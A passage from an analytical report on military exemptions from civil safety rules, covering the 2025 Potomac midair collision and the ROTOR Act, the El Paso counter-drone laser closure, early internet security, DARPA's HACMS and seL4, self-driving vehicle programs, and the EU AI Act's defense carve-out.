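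The immediate reason for the missing signal was that somebody had set the transponder incorrectly, most likely when the Army installed it in April 2023. Under the exception for sensitive missions, the crew did not have to broadcast, because the Pentagon considered the flight's routes and landing sites sensitive. But about eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to a mode that should have turned the broadcast on, probably so that others could see them near the airport. Army procedure forbade changing the mode in flight.

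That fault went unnoticed for 21 months, during which there was no record of an ADS-B signal from the helicopter. The exemption probably did matter here, because the unit could often fly legally without broadcasting, so nobody had much reason to look for a fault when the signal was missing. On an airliner, such a gap would stand out. The Army's check after installation had missed the fault, and the Army had no regular inspection that would have caught it later. Inspectors then found incorrect settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion.

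Near misses are also harder to learn from when an aircraft does not broadcast its position. When a helicopter triggers a collision warning in an airliner, the helicopter's crew may never find out. Investigators found that the other aircraft can be hard to identify months later, particularly if it was not broadcasting. An Army representative told the NTSB that information about these warnings would have been useful, but the Army did not ask the FAA for it and did not take part in the program through which airlines and the FAA share safety data.

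The broader exemption from civil oversight contributed more to the accident than the missing signal did. FAA rules require airlines to run a safety management system, which means looking for hazards in their own flight data and reports. The Army had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, although Pentagon policy called for stronger safety checks than the Army had. Army safety staff did not know that helicopters were exceeding the altitude limit on the northern part of Route 4, where 260 of 523 helicopter flights did so at some point. Military aircraft made up most of the area's helicopter traffic. Pilots in the brigade had filed no operational hazard reports in the year before the accident. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade's five battalions shared one full-time safety manager, who could spend about half his time on flight safety.

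Civil rules would have given the Army several more chances to discover that its helicopters were flying too high, but they would not necessarily have prevented the collision. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, had the required safety system and also failed to recognize the danger. The FAA had better data than either operator.

The Black Hawk is an established design and was flown by a trained crew, and investigators found no mechanical failure that caused the accident. The case matters for autonomous systems because even a sound aircraft can endanger civilians if its operator does not have to share information with the people around it. An uncrewed aircraft depends more heavily on electronic signals than a crewed one. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, a delivery drone could have as much trouble detecting a military helicopter that is not broadcasting as detecting a light aircraft that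 lacks the equipment to broadcast.

The accident also gave the public an unusually detailed view of the Army's safety practices. The NTSB ran the public inquiry because an airliner was involved. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, eight of them to the Army. The US government has admitted fault, according to Just Helicopters.

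### The ROTOR Act

Before the collision, the NTSB had urged the FAA to require ADS-B In. Homendy counted 17 such recommendations since 2006. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA told the board that it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements at that time. The equipment costs about $1,500 to $3,000 for small aircraft, by the Eno Center's estimate. The center also cites a study of accidents from 2013 to 2017 in which aircraft with ADS-B In had an 89 percent lower rate of fatal accidents. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of owner who buys safety equipment voluntarily.

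The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill to expand the use of ADS-B, in December 2025. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The two chambers then spent months negotiating, particularly over military aircraft. On 17 November 2026 the transportation committees announced an agreement on civil aircraft that left the military provisions unsettled (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Three days later Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas warned that the debate could run into 2027 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*).

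On 7 December the transportation and armed services committees of both chambers announced a final text. Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out, including military ones, would also have to use ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. Larger aircraft would need built-in cockpit systems with visible and audible alerts, while some others could use portable devices, according to Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*. A new office would coordinate between the FAA and the Defense Department, and the FAA would review helicopter routes nationwide.

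The bill also narrows the exception in 91.225(f). Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that special mission aircraft would keep an exception. The FAA would have a year to revise its regulations and its agreements with the agencies, and would then review the exceptions every year, as the bill requires. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight, and the GAO would compare how agencies used the exception before and after the change.

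The compromise is reasonable because an aircraft escorting a president or tracking a suspected terrorist needs to hide its position, while a helicopter crew on an annual evaluation usually does not. Under the new text, the Black Hawk would probably have had to broadcast its position in January 2025, since the purpose of its flight was to evaluate a pilot. The effect of the new text will depend largely on how broadly the armed forces interpret "special mission" and whether the annual reviewers check that flights labeled this way qualify.

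The ROTOR Act alone would not have repaired the Black Hawk's transponder. The NTSB separately recommended that the armed forces check at least once a year that each aircraft's transponder is broadcasting correctly, and that they let crews turn on the signal in flight. By 7 December, 47 of the board's 50 recommendations were still open and the ROTOR Act was not yet law. Congress was expected to consider it in a larger package at the end of the year before sending it to the president.

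### The laser at El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026 the FAA announced it was closing the airspace around El Paso below 18,000 feet for ten days. It lifted the closure the next morning. In the meantime the airport serving a city of nearly 700,000 people stopped flights, and medical evacuation aircraft had to go elsewhere. Local officials complained that nobody had warned them.

The Trump administration initially blamed the closure on an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drones. But people familiar with the dispute told reporters that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a laser weapon against drones near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside the airport, before the Pentagon and the FAA had finished discussing its safety. They said the FAA then closed the airspace to protect airliners. Some reports said one target turned out to be a party balloon.

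A laser can disable a small drone by heating it until a part fails. A beam that misses can travel far beyond its target instead of falling to the ground like a bullet, and it might dazzle a pilot or damage an aircraft's sensors. The danger depends on the beam's power, the direction it points and how quickly the system shuts off, and a civil regulator would want all three measured before letting airliners fly nearby.

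About two weeks later, the FAA closed more airspace, around Fort Hancock, roughly 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Members of Congress said the military had used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. The agencies were now a danger to each other as well as to airline passengers. In March the Pentagon and the FAA tested a laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to address the FAA's safety concerns. The tests were sensible, but they came after the weapon's use had twice led the FAA to close airspace.

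The Pentagon's senior review under Directive 3000.09 would probably not have prevented what happened at El Paso, because a laser of this kind could fall under the directive's exemptions. In addition, defense officials conduct that review, while the missing approval concerned civil aircraft.

### The pressure to approve faster

In November 2026 federal agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on countering unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety, DefenseScoop reported. Hegseth issued a corrected version of his guidance on counter-drone weapons, dated 5 November, the same month. It tells senior Pentagon and military officials to record as a "risk of inaction" any delay or denial of their requests to use such weapons. They must report each one to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates counter-drone work, according to Vincent.

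The military has a serious argument for speed. Unauthorized drones have recently flown over US bases and other sensitive sites in growing numbers. Some reportedly came in coordinated swarms and stayed for long periods, which raised fears of foreign surveillance. Ukraine has shown what cheap drones can do. A commander who waits weeks for permission may lose aircraft on the ground, a loss that may never be included in an ordinary safety review. Hegseth called small drones "the defining threat of our time" and wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against them.

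Recording the consequences of refusing a request is useful in principle, because officials can otherwise use caution as an excuse. But the instruction burdens only officials who refuse. Their refusals go on record with a task force whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use. The guidance, as Vincent describes it, does not ask for a matching report when an approved weapon endangers an airliner. The Pentagon's hazard standard does require somebody to sign for the risk of using a system, but that person can be someone inside the program. An official who wants another week to hear from the FAA may now worry that asking for it will reflect badly on their own office.

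A fairer form would record, side by side, the harm a drone might do to the base in the next week and the harm the weapon might do to aircraft within its range. It could also list who supplied each estimate. The FAA could provide the estimate of the risk to aircraft.

### Who judges the need, and who can refuse

In both cases the exempt agency judged its own need. The Pentagon decided that flights around Washington were sensitive, and the FAA had agreed in advance not to question such decisions. At El Paso the Pentagon and the border agency decided that the drone threat justified using the laser before the safety talks finished.

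Near Washington, the FAA had the power to move the helicopter route and to change an authorization that harmed air traffic, but it lacked some information, such as the Army's flight data, and made poor use of what it had. At El Paso, it knew enough about the laser to be worried but could not order the border officers to stop using it, so it could only remove the airliners. Federal counter-drone law requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA when its actions may affect aviation safety, but does not require the FAA's approval.

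Closing the airspace protected passengers and made the dispute public within hours. The near misses around Washington had continued for years without drawing the same public attention, because none forced anyone to stop flying. But a regulator can't close a city's airport every time it disagrees with the Pentagon, and closures burden travelers and patients instead of the agency that caused the danger.

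The ROTOR Act would improve the FAA's information through audits and yearly reviews, and it would take some decisions away from the Pentagon by defining in law which flights cannot count as sensitive. The November memorandum on drones is an interagency agreement, which generally lasts only as long as the agencies' leaders support it. Under a stronger arrangement for lasers, the FAA would set safe directions, power levels and shutoff requirements for each site in advance, and the commander could fire within those limits without calling the FAA while a drone was overhead. The FAA would also know about the weapon before anyone used it.

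## Computer networks, secure software and self-driving vehicles

A defense exemption gives the armed forces a head start in aviation, where civilians ordinarily cannot fly an aircraft that no authority has approved. Computer networks never needed such approval, and American road law imposes few requirements on a car before its sale. The internet, some unusually secure software and the driverless taxi all have roots in the Defense Department, but mostly through military funding and purchasing rather than exemptions. Funding pays for research and development, purchasing lets an armed service write requirements into its contracts, and an exemption removes a rule that binds everybody else. People often confuse the three, and so credit or blame exemptions for the results of funding or purchasing.

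### A network for people who trusted each other

The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, started the ARPANET in 1969 so that researchers at universities and contractors could share computers. Most users worked for institutions with the same sponsor, and a misbehaving user was usually easy to find. In 1983 the network switched to TCP/IP, the set of rules for moving data that the internet still uses.

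Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, listed the designers' seven goals in order of importance. Keeping the network working when parts of it failed came first, and accounting for who used its resources came last. Clark, who had led much of the design work, attributed this order to the military setting and thought a commercial network would have reversed it. The goals do not include protection against hostile users.

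That omission shaped the protocols. Every data packet carries a sender's address, but the equipment that forwards the packet need not check that the address is true. The 1982 email standard likewise let senders claim any name. Commercial providers inherited these rules when they took over the network in the 1990s, and criminals have used them ever since to forge messages and flood websites with traffic whose origin is hidden.

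Instead of relying on the same trust, the military protected its own computers by separating them, much as the services later kept large drones away from other air traffic. In 1983 it moved 68 of the ARPANET's 113 nodes to a separate network, MILNET, with only a few controlled gateways to the rest, and it kept classified traffic on encrypted networks. This separation did not help civilians who remained on the open network.

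### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It had several ways of breaking in, which Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* traced to flaws in utility programs for a common family of Unix systems. One program, which told callers who was logged in, accepted more text than it had room for, so the worm could overwrite part of the machine's memory with its own instructions. A mail program had a testing feature that let a stranger send commands in place of a message. The worm also guessed passwords. Once it had a user's account, it looked for other machines that were set up to let that user in from the first machine without a password.

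Morris had programmed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy, but to ignore the answer one time in seven in case an administrator had made the computer falsely report one. This was so often that copies piled up until the computers had no capacity left for anything else. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, and university experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but GAO found that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive. During the outbreak, the Defense Department cut the gateways between MILNET and the rest of the network. Civilian universities could not disconnect in the same way without losing the network they worked on.

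The worm is better evidence about the habits of the early internet than about its protocols. TCP/IP delivered the worm's packets as designed. The faults were in the programs at each end, and a simple check on the length of incoming text would have blocked one of the ways in. The password-free logins, though, reflected the trust within a small community, and the response to the worm relied on the same trust. In *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989), GAO blamed weak security at individual sites, slow repair of known software faults and the lack of anyone in charge of security for the whole network.

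Within weeks, DARPA set up and funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of security problems and coordinate the response, a model many countries later copied. A court convicted Morris in 1990 and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

### Openness, cost and export limits

Some engineers and historians doubt that the internet's military origins explain much of its insecurity. Personal computers did not originate in the military, and the software companies wrote for them in the 1980s and 1990s was at least as easy to attack. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread through office email because Microsoft's software would run programs that arrived as attachments.

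Openness was also attractive because anybody could attach a new machine or invent a new service without asking permission. That is much of why TCP/IP beat the more controlled networks that telephone companies offered. Checking every user would have sacrificed some of that openness and cost money, at a time when computers were slow and encrypting each packet would have taken a large share of their capacity.

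Secrecy and export law then kept good encryption away from civilians. Vint Cerf, one of the two main designers of TCP/IP, has recalled working with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure version of the network in the 1970s. The technology was classified, so he could not share it with his civilian colleagues. Until 1996 the United States controlled the export of strong encryption as a munition, and it did not relax the limits substantially until 2000. Netscape therefore sold a browser abroad whose secret keys were effectively 40 bits long, while American customers could have 128-bit keys. At a million guesses a second, an attacker could try every 40-bit key in under 13 days, but trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. Many servers still accepted the weak export versions in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers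 to use them.

The counter-view is right that DARPA's sponsorship did not make the internet's insecurity inevitable. That does not absolve the defense establishment, though, because the export limits were a national-security policy. The government paid for an open network and then restricted the best tools for protecting it. Neither step involved a defense exemption, since no civil law required a network to be secure.

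### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The Defense Department was a much stricter customer than any company when it bought computers for secret work. In 1983 the NSA's computer security center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It graded systems by the protection they offered and by assurance, the strength of the evidence that the protection worked.

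The last column gives the rough equivalent in the Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book.

| Orange Book grade | Main requirement | Common Criteria level |
|---|---|---|
| D | None met | None |
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | EAL2 |
| C2 | Each user logs in individually, and the system records what they do | EAL3 |
| B1 | Files carry labels such as "secret", which the system enforces whatever the owner wants | EAL4 |
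| B2 | The labels cover all resources, and the designers have searched for hidden ways to leak data | EAL5 |
| B3 | The security core is small enough to analyze and test thoroughly | EAL6 |
| A1 | As B3, with mathematical proof that the design enforces the security policy | EAL7 |

Moving from B3 to A1 added no new protection. It gave the buyer only better evidence that the existing protection worked, which is also what a civil certifier wants from an aircraft maker. NSA staff carried out the evaluations, which could take years.

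The policy had less influence than intended. In 1987 the government told its agencies to use C2 systems by 1992, but many kept buying unevaluated products because they were newer and cheaper. Digital Equipment Corporation built a system meant for grade A1 but cancelled it in 1990, when it had few prospective customers and export controls limited foreign sales. Microsoft's Windows NT earned a C2 rating in 1995, but only for a computer with no network connection, at a time when most buyers wanted computers mainly for networking.

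Military requirements also did not fit civilian needs well. Clark, the network designer, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in 1987 that a business worries less about who can read its records than about who can change them. For example, a bank needs two people to approve a payment, and a "secret" label does not ensure that.

European governments published their own criteria in 1991, which graded a product's security functions separately from assurance, the evidence that those functions work. A buyer could therefore ask for the protections a bank needs and the level of evidence a spy agency would require. The American, Canadian and European schemes merged into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. Participating countries recognize each other's certificates, now generally only at the lower levels. A manufacturer states what its product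 protects against and pays a licensed laboratory to check the claim. Makers of chips for passports and bank cards use the scheme heavily, and the EU adopted its own voluntary version in 2024.

A certificate is only as useful as the claim it certifies. Windows 2000 was certified at level EAL4 in 2002 against a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. In August 2003, the Blaster worm infected huge numbers of Windows machines. The evaluators had assessed the system against the profile they were given, but its assumption about users does not hold on the internet.

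### What HACMS proved

The Orange Book's top grade required proof about a system's design but not its code. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program began in 2012 with the aim of proving properties of code. It relied on formal methods, which treat a program as a mathematical object and use software to check each step of a proof about it.

The HACMS program began by letting a "red team" of professional hackers attack its vehicles for six weeks with full access to the source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the team connected to a hobbyist quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers thought their Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots, was immune to such attacks. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team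 soon got into its flight computer too.

Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 lines of the quadcopter's code. They proved that it was memory safe, which rules out attacks like the worm's oversized text, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorized sender. They also proved that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually reach its motors. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and failed to break in.

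A manufacturer can rarely replace all of a machine's software, so the next trial included some code that the researchers chose not to verify. The quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). The researchers used seL4 to put the verified communication software in one compartment and ordinary Linux, with a camera program, in another. They gave the red team complete control of the Linux compartment. The team destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying but could not escape the compartment or disturb the flight.

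Boeing reorganized the Little Bird's software in a similar way, and the red team failed again. DARPA repeated the attack in flight with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. In 2021 it invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to steal the quadcopter, and none succeeded.

Six weeks of failed attacks would be modest evidence alone, since a more skilled attacker with more time might succeed. The proofs are the main evidence of security, and the trials tested whether their assumptions held in a real machine. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. An enemy could still jam the radio link.

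A proof also covers only what somebody wrote down as correct behavior. In the HACMS trial, the camera software was unproved but isolated from the flight controls. The isolation stops an intruder from reaching the controls through the camera, but it doesn't ensure that the camera program will recognize a child on a landing pad. The researchers' partial answer was a proved monitor that overrides other software and keeps the vehicle inside a set area. This limits where a neural network's mistakes can do harm, which is more useful on a test range than over a city.

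### seL4 in 2026

The seL4 kernel came from NICTA, an Australian public research center, not from the military. Researchers there finished the main proof in July 2009 and released the kernel and its proofs as open source in 2014. Verifying 8,500 lines of code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). At that rate, an operating system of ten million lines would need about 13,000 person-years. The true figure would be higher, because the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. Researchers now use language models to write some of these proofs, which may reduce the effort required.

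The central proof shows that the code does what its specification describes. Other proofs show that the specification can keep programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission, and that the compiled program matches the source code. The proofs do not cover the start-up code or a small amount of low-level code, and they cannot rule out leaks through the timing of operations. The main proofs also apply to only one processor core at a time.

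Faults have occurred in the parts of the seL4 kernel that its proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical fault that let a program with enough privileges crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified versions. The fault lay in an operation that the proof assumed to be correct. The standard tools for building seL4 systems do not give ordinary components those privileges. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, a later release fixed more faults in code outside the proofs, some of them reported by the AI company Anthropic. These faults are compatible with the proofs, and engineers can use them to decide where to look for trouble.

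Heiser reports that seL4 now runs in national-security systems and in electric cars from the Chinese company NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, the Netherlands-based company MEP uses it in equipment that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. But adoption has been slow, because the kernel comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and few engineers know how to build on it. Most successful users worked closely with its creators or hired their graduates.

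Fisher and colleagues had instead wanted military contracts to demand proofs of correctness, so that companies would acquire the skill and reuse it in civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Congress went part of the way in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which, as Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale*, told the Pentagon to study the HACMS methods, but a study does not create a market for them. DARPA is still paying to extend the seL4 proofs, but the best-known civilian product to use the kernel is a Chinese family car, and no American military contract required its maker to use seL4.

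### The DARPA challenges

In 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA tried to speed up the technology with prize races open to anyone, hoping to eventually take soldiers out of dangerous jobs such as driving supply convoys. The results for the first two races come from DARPA (2014).

| Race | Course | Finishers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
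| March 2004 | 142 miles of Mojave Desert | None of 15; the best went 7.5 miles | Nobody won the $1 million |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert in southern Nevada | 5 | Stanford, in 6 hours 53 minutes ($2 million) |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 6 of 11 | Carnegie Mellon's team ($2 million) |

DARPA's 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, required vehicles to obey California's driving rules among other cars. According to DARPA's account, the precautions included more than four miles of barriers, a chase vehicle with an emergency stop behind each robot, and 30 ordinary cars with safety cages and professional drivers. Officials stopped one robot truck moments before it would have driven into a building. Two other robots bumped each other at low speed, and DARPA let them continue.

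A closed course needs no exemption from road law because the public doesn't use it. DARPA also paid for a competition rather than for vehicles, and the most valuable result was a group of people who knew how to build self-driving vehicles. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, who had led Carnegie Mellon's engineering, for the self-driving project it started in 2009, which became Waymo. Velodyne, a loudspeaker company whose founder had entered the first race, made the spinning laser sensor that most of the 2007 finishers carried.

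### Robotaxis before military trucks

Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. By May 2024 it was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, counted about 4,000 Waymo vehicles in 14 cities by November 2026. At 500,000 rides a week, that is about 18 trips per vehicle per day.

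The Army's main program to automate supply trucks, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, adds self-driving kits to an existing heavy truck and is still preparing its prototypes for soldiers. In December 2023 the Army awarded three companies $14.8 million for four prototypes each (Higgins, 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*). Officials hoped to have trucks in the fleet as soon as 2027 (Breaking Defense, 2025, *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*). The Army has since chosen Carnegie Robotics and aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027 (Defense Daily, *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*). In June 2026 the Army Contracting Command (2026) invited the company to bid for a ten-year production contract.

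The Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles in June 2026. The contract is worth nearly $20 million, and the vehicles will serve air defense units (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). Smaller machines are still in trials, and the Army plans to test supply-hauling robots in Minnesota for use in the Arctic (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

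A taxi in Phoenix has an easier job than a truck in a war zone, so comparing the two overstates Waymo's lead. Waymo's cars drive on paved streets that the company has mapped in detail, in cities it chose, and can get advice from remote workers. An Army truck may have to cross unmapped ground while an enemy jams its signals. Freight is a closer comparison, and civilian companies lead there too. Aurora began hauling commercial loads between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025.

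### Why the exemption did not put the military first

Trucks built for the Army are exempt from the federal safety standards, but those standards were not holding back companies like Waymo. No federal rule required self-driving software to be approved before it went on the road, and Waymo put its system in ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals, which already met the standards. The Army's trucks also have cabs and controls for a driver, so the exemption does little for the Army.

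States could still refuse permission. Arizona required little more than a written assurance that the vehicles would obey the law, while California required permits and reports. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service in December 2024. California's oversight hurt Cruise's business but did not stop Waymo from growing fast, and the public learned about the accident in a way it rarely does about military ones.

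Money explains much more of the gap. Waymo raised $16 billion in one funding round in early 2026, over a thousand times the Army's initial award for its prototype trucks. A robotaxi company has a commercial reason to spend heavily because it saves a driver's wages on every trip. The Army already employs its drivers, and the roadside bombs that made convoys deadly in Iraq and Afghanistan became less pressing once those wars wound down. In February 2025 Michelle Donahue, the general responsible for Army logistics training and doctrine, warned that a stopgap budget law could delay the truck program, Janes reported. The government generally cannot start new programs under such a law.

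In Ukraine, ground robots carry supplies and bring back wounded soldiers under fire, though a person usually steers them by remote control. An exemption seems to help most when an armed service has both an urgent job for a machine and the money to buy it.

The American military is borrowing self-driving technology from the civilian side. The Army's truck program set out to use advances in commercial self-driving, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Navigation Kits*. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that commercially owned cars and vans began mapping routes at Fort Benning, Georgia, in November 2026, under a program that offers up to $30 million in prizes. The Defense Department has more than 150,000 sedans, vans and other ordinary vehicles that such cars might replace. People drive the test vehicles at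 first, and safety drivers will stay aboard during testing before any fully driverless trips, a sequence the companies developed on public roads. The federal exemption does not cover these commercially owned cars.

### Funding, purchasing and exemption compared

The three kinds of involvement differ partly in what would have stopped a civilian company from doing the same thing.

| Case | What the military provided | What would have stopped a civilian company |
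|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | Funding | No commercial reason to pay for it |
| Orange Book systems | Purchasing | Few civilian buyers for so much assurance |
| HACMS | Funding | The cost and scarcity of expertise |
| DARPA challenges | Funding, as prizes | A risky investment with a distant return |
| K-MAX cargo drone in Afghanistan | Funding, purchasing and freedom from civil approval | Lack of a civil certificate, and few customers |

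Of these cases, only the K-MAX depended on being exempt from a civil rule, so it is unfair to credit exemptions with the driverless taxi or blame them for the insecure internet. The same caution applies to language models, which private investors funded and civilians used first.

Funding gives the military the least control over what happens later. DARPA could not decide what Google did with the people it hired, and it did not require internet companies to check a sender's address. Purchasing gives more control, but only when the buyer accounts for a large share of the seller's business. In the early 1960s the Minuteman missile and Apollo programs bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made, and their strict requirements improved the reliability of chips for everyone. By the time of the Orange Book, the Pentagon was one customer among many, and companies could ignore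 its requirements.

The vehicle exemption does not prevent the Army from requiring a supplier to prove parts of its software correct or report every failure. For a truck built to an Army contract, that contract may be the main place to set such a requirement. DARPA has already applied the HACMS tools to self-driving convoy trucks. The Army is also a large enough customer for automated supply trucks that a company seeking a ten-year production contract would have good reason to comply.

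## Defense carve-outs in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, one of the broadest laws on artificial intelligence, does not cover military systems. As in the EU's aviation law, the exclusion depends on the activity, so an army and its private contractor can both rely on it. Either can lose it by using the same system for a non-military purpose.

Outside the exclusion, the Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices and classes other uses as "high-risk", including hiring, border control and facial recognition. High-risk systems require a conformity assessment, in which the provider (the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name) shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Most other AI systems are subject to light duties or none. The high-risk requirements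 were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that companies supply them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2 Scope*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act). EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' reasons for the military exclusion.

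The words "where and in so far" make the exclusion partial. The same copy of a program can be exempt from the Act during an army exercise and covered by it during a police search the next day.

The Act's defense exemption covers a company's system only if the company supplies it exclusively for defense. A company that also supplies the system for any other purpose must make it comply with the Act. Recital 24 adds that the army may still use that system for military purposes, and that this use stays outside the Act. The company and its military customer can therefore have different duties for the same product.

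The phrase "with or without modification" lets an army use a commercial product as it is, or rebuild it, without bringing its own use under the Act. The Act otherwise treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its new provider, with all of a provider's duties.

The exclusion in Article 2(3) also covers private firms because it applies "regardless of the type of entity." A contractor that flies surveillance drones for a defense ministry is treated the same way as soldiers would be. Unlike the American rule on chartered aircraft, Article 2(3) does not require a ministry to designate anything or a company to register its claim, so outsiders may not learn that anyone has relied on the exclusion.

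Recital 24 also covers systems that leave military use "temporarily or permanently". Whoever uses such a system for a civilian, humanitarian or policing purpose must ensure that it complies with the Act, unless it already does. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports that Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, also thinks this applies to even brief civilian use. Article 2(3) does not mention temporary use, but its phrase "in so far" suggests the same reading.

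Article 2(3) also exempts some systems that are not supplied in the EU. If an American firm analyzes drone footage in Virginia and sends the results to a European army, the Act does not apply as long as the results are used in the EU only for military purposes.

### One camera under four arrangements

Suppose a European company makes software that detects human shapes in drone video and marks each person it finds, without identifying anyone.

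If the company sells the camera system only to an army, neither the company nor the army has any duty under the Act. No civil authority checks what footage the company trained the system on or how often it fails to detect a person.

If the company also sells the camera to police, it must make the product comply, though the army's own use remains excluded. The company could instead build a separate military version, which would not have to comply. Compliance may not involve much, however, because a camera that helps officers find a lost hiker may fall outside the Act's list of high-risk police uses, which covers such things as lie detection, weighing evidence and predicting who will offend. The same camera at a border would probably be high-risk, because the Act also lists systems for detecting people in border control. If the company added face matching, the police version would become high-risk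 too, and officers could use it live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent attack.

If an army lends the camera for flood rescue, the Act's military exclusion no longer covers that use. Recital 24 makes whoever uses the camera responsible for compliance, which would be the army if soldiers fly the drone and the rescue service if its own staff do. Marking people on rooftops is probably not a high-risk use, but ranking who should get a boat first may be, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that set priorities for sending emergency services. When lives are in imminent danger, the Act lets a civil protection authority start using a high-risk system and request permission during or after the rescue. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system and discard the results.

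The last arrangement, in which the company sells only to the army but has built the camera on a general-purpose model, is the hardest to classify. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that other firms build into their products. The Act requires developers of these models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. Article 2(3) excludes only "AI systems", while the paragraphs on scientific research and pre-market testing exclude "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, the military exclusion therefore does not cover models.

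A developer that sells its model in the EU keeps its duties under the AI Act even if one of its customers uses the model in military cameras. It must still give firms that build on the model information about its abilities and limits. The camera maker may therefore receive information that nobody would have had to produce for the cameras themselves, which Article 2(3) exempts.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company trains solely for a defense ministry. Read literally, the Act would cover it, but Article 2(3) also provides that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and a government would surely invoke that sentence.

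| Arrangement | The camera's maker | The camera's user |
|---|---|---|
| Sold only to an army | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Sold to an army and to police | Must make the product comply | Army outside, police inside |
| Sold only to an army, then lent for flood rescue | Outside the Act for the military sale | Must ensure compliance during the rescue |
| Sold only to an army, built on a general-purpose model | Outside the Act, but the model's developer has duties if it sells the model in the EU | Outside the Act |

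### Checking a military system after its makers have finished it

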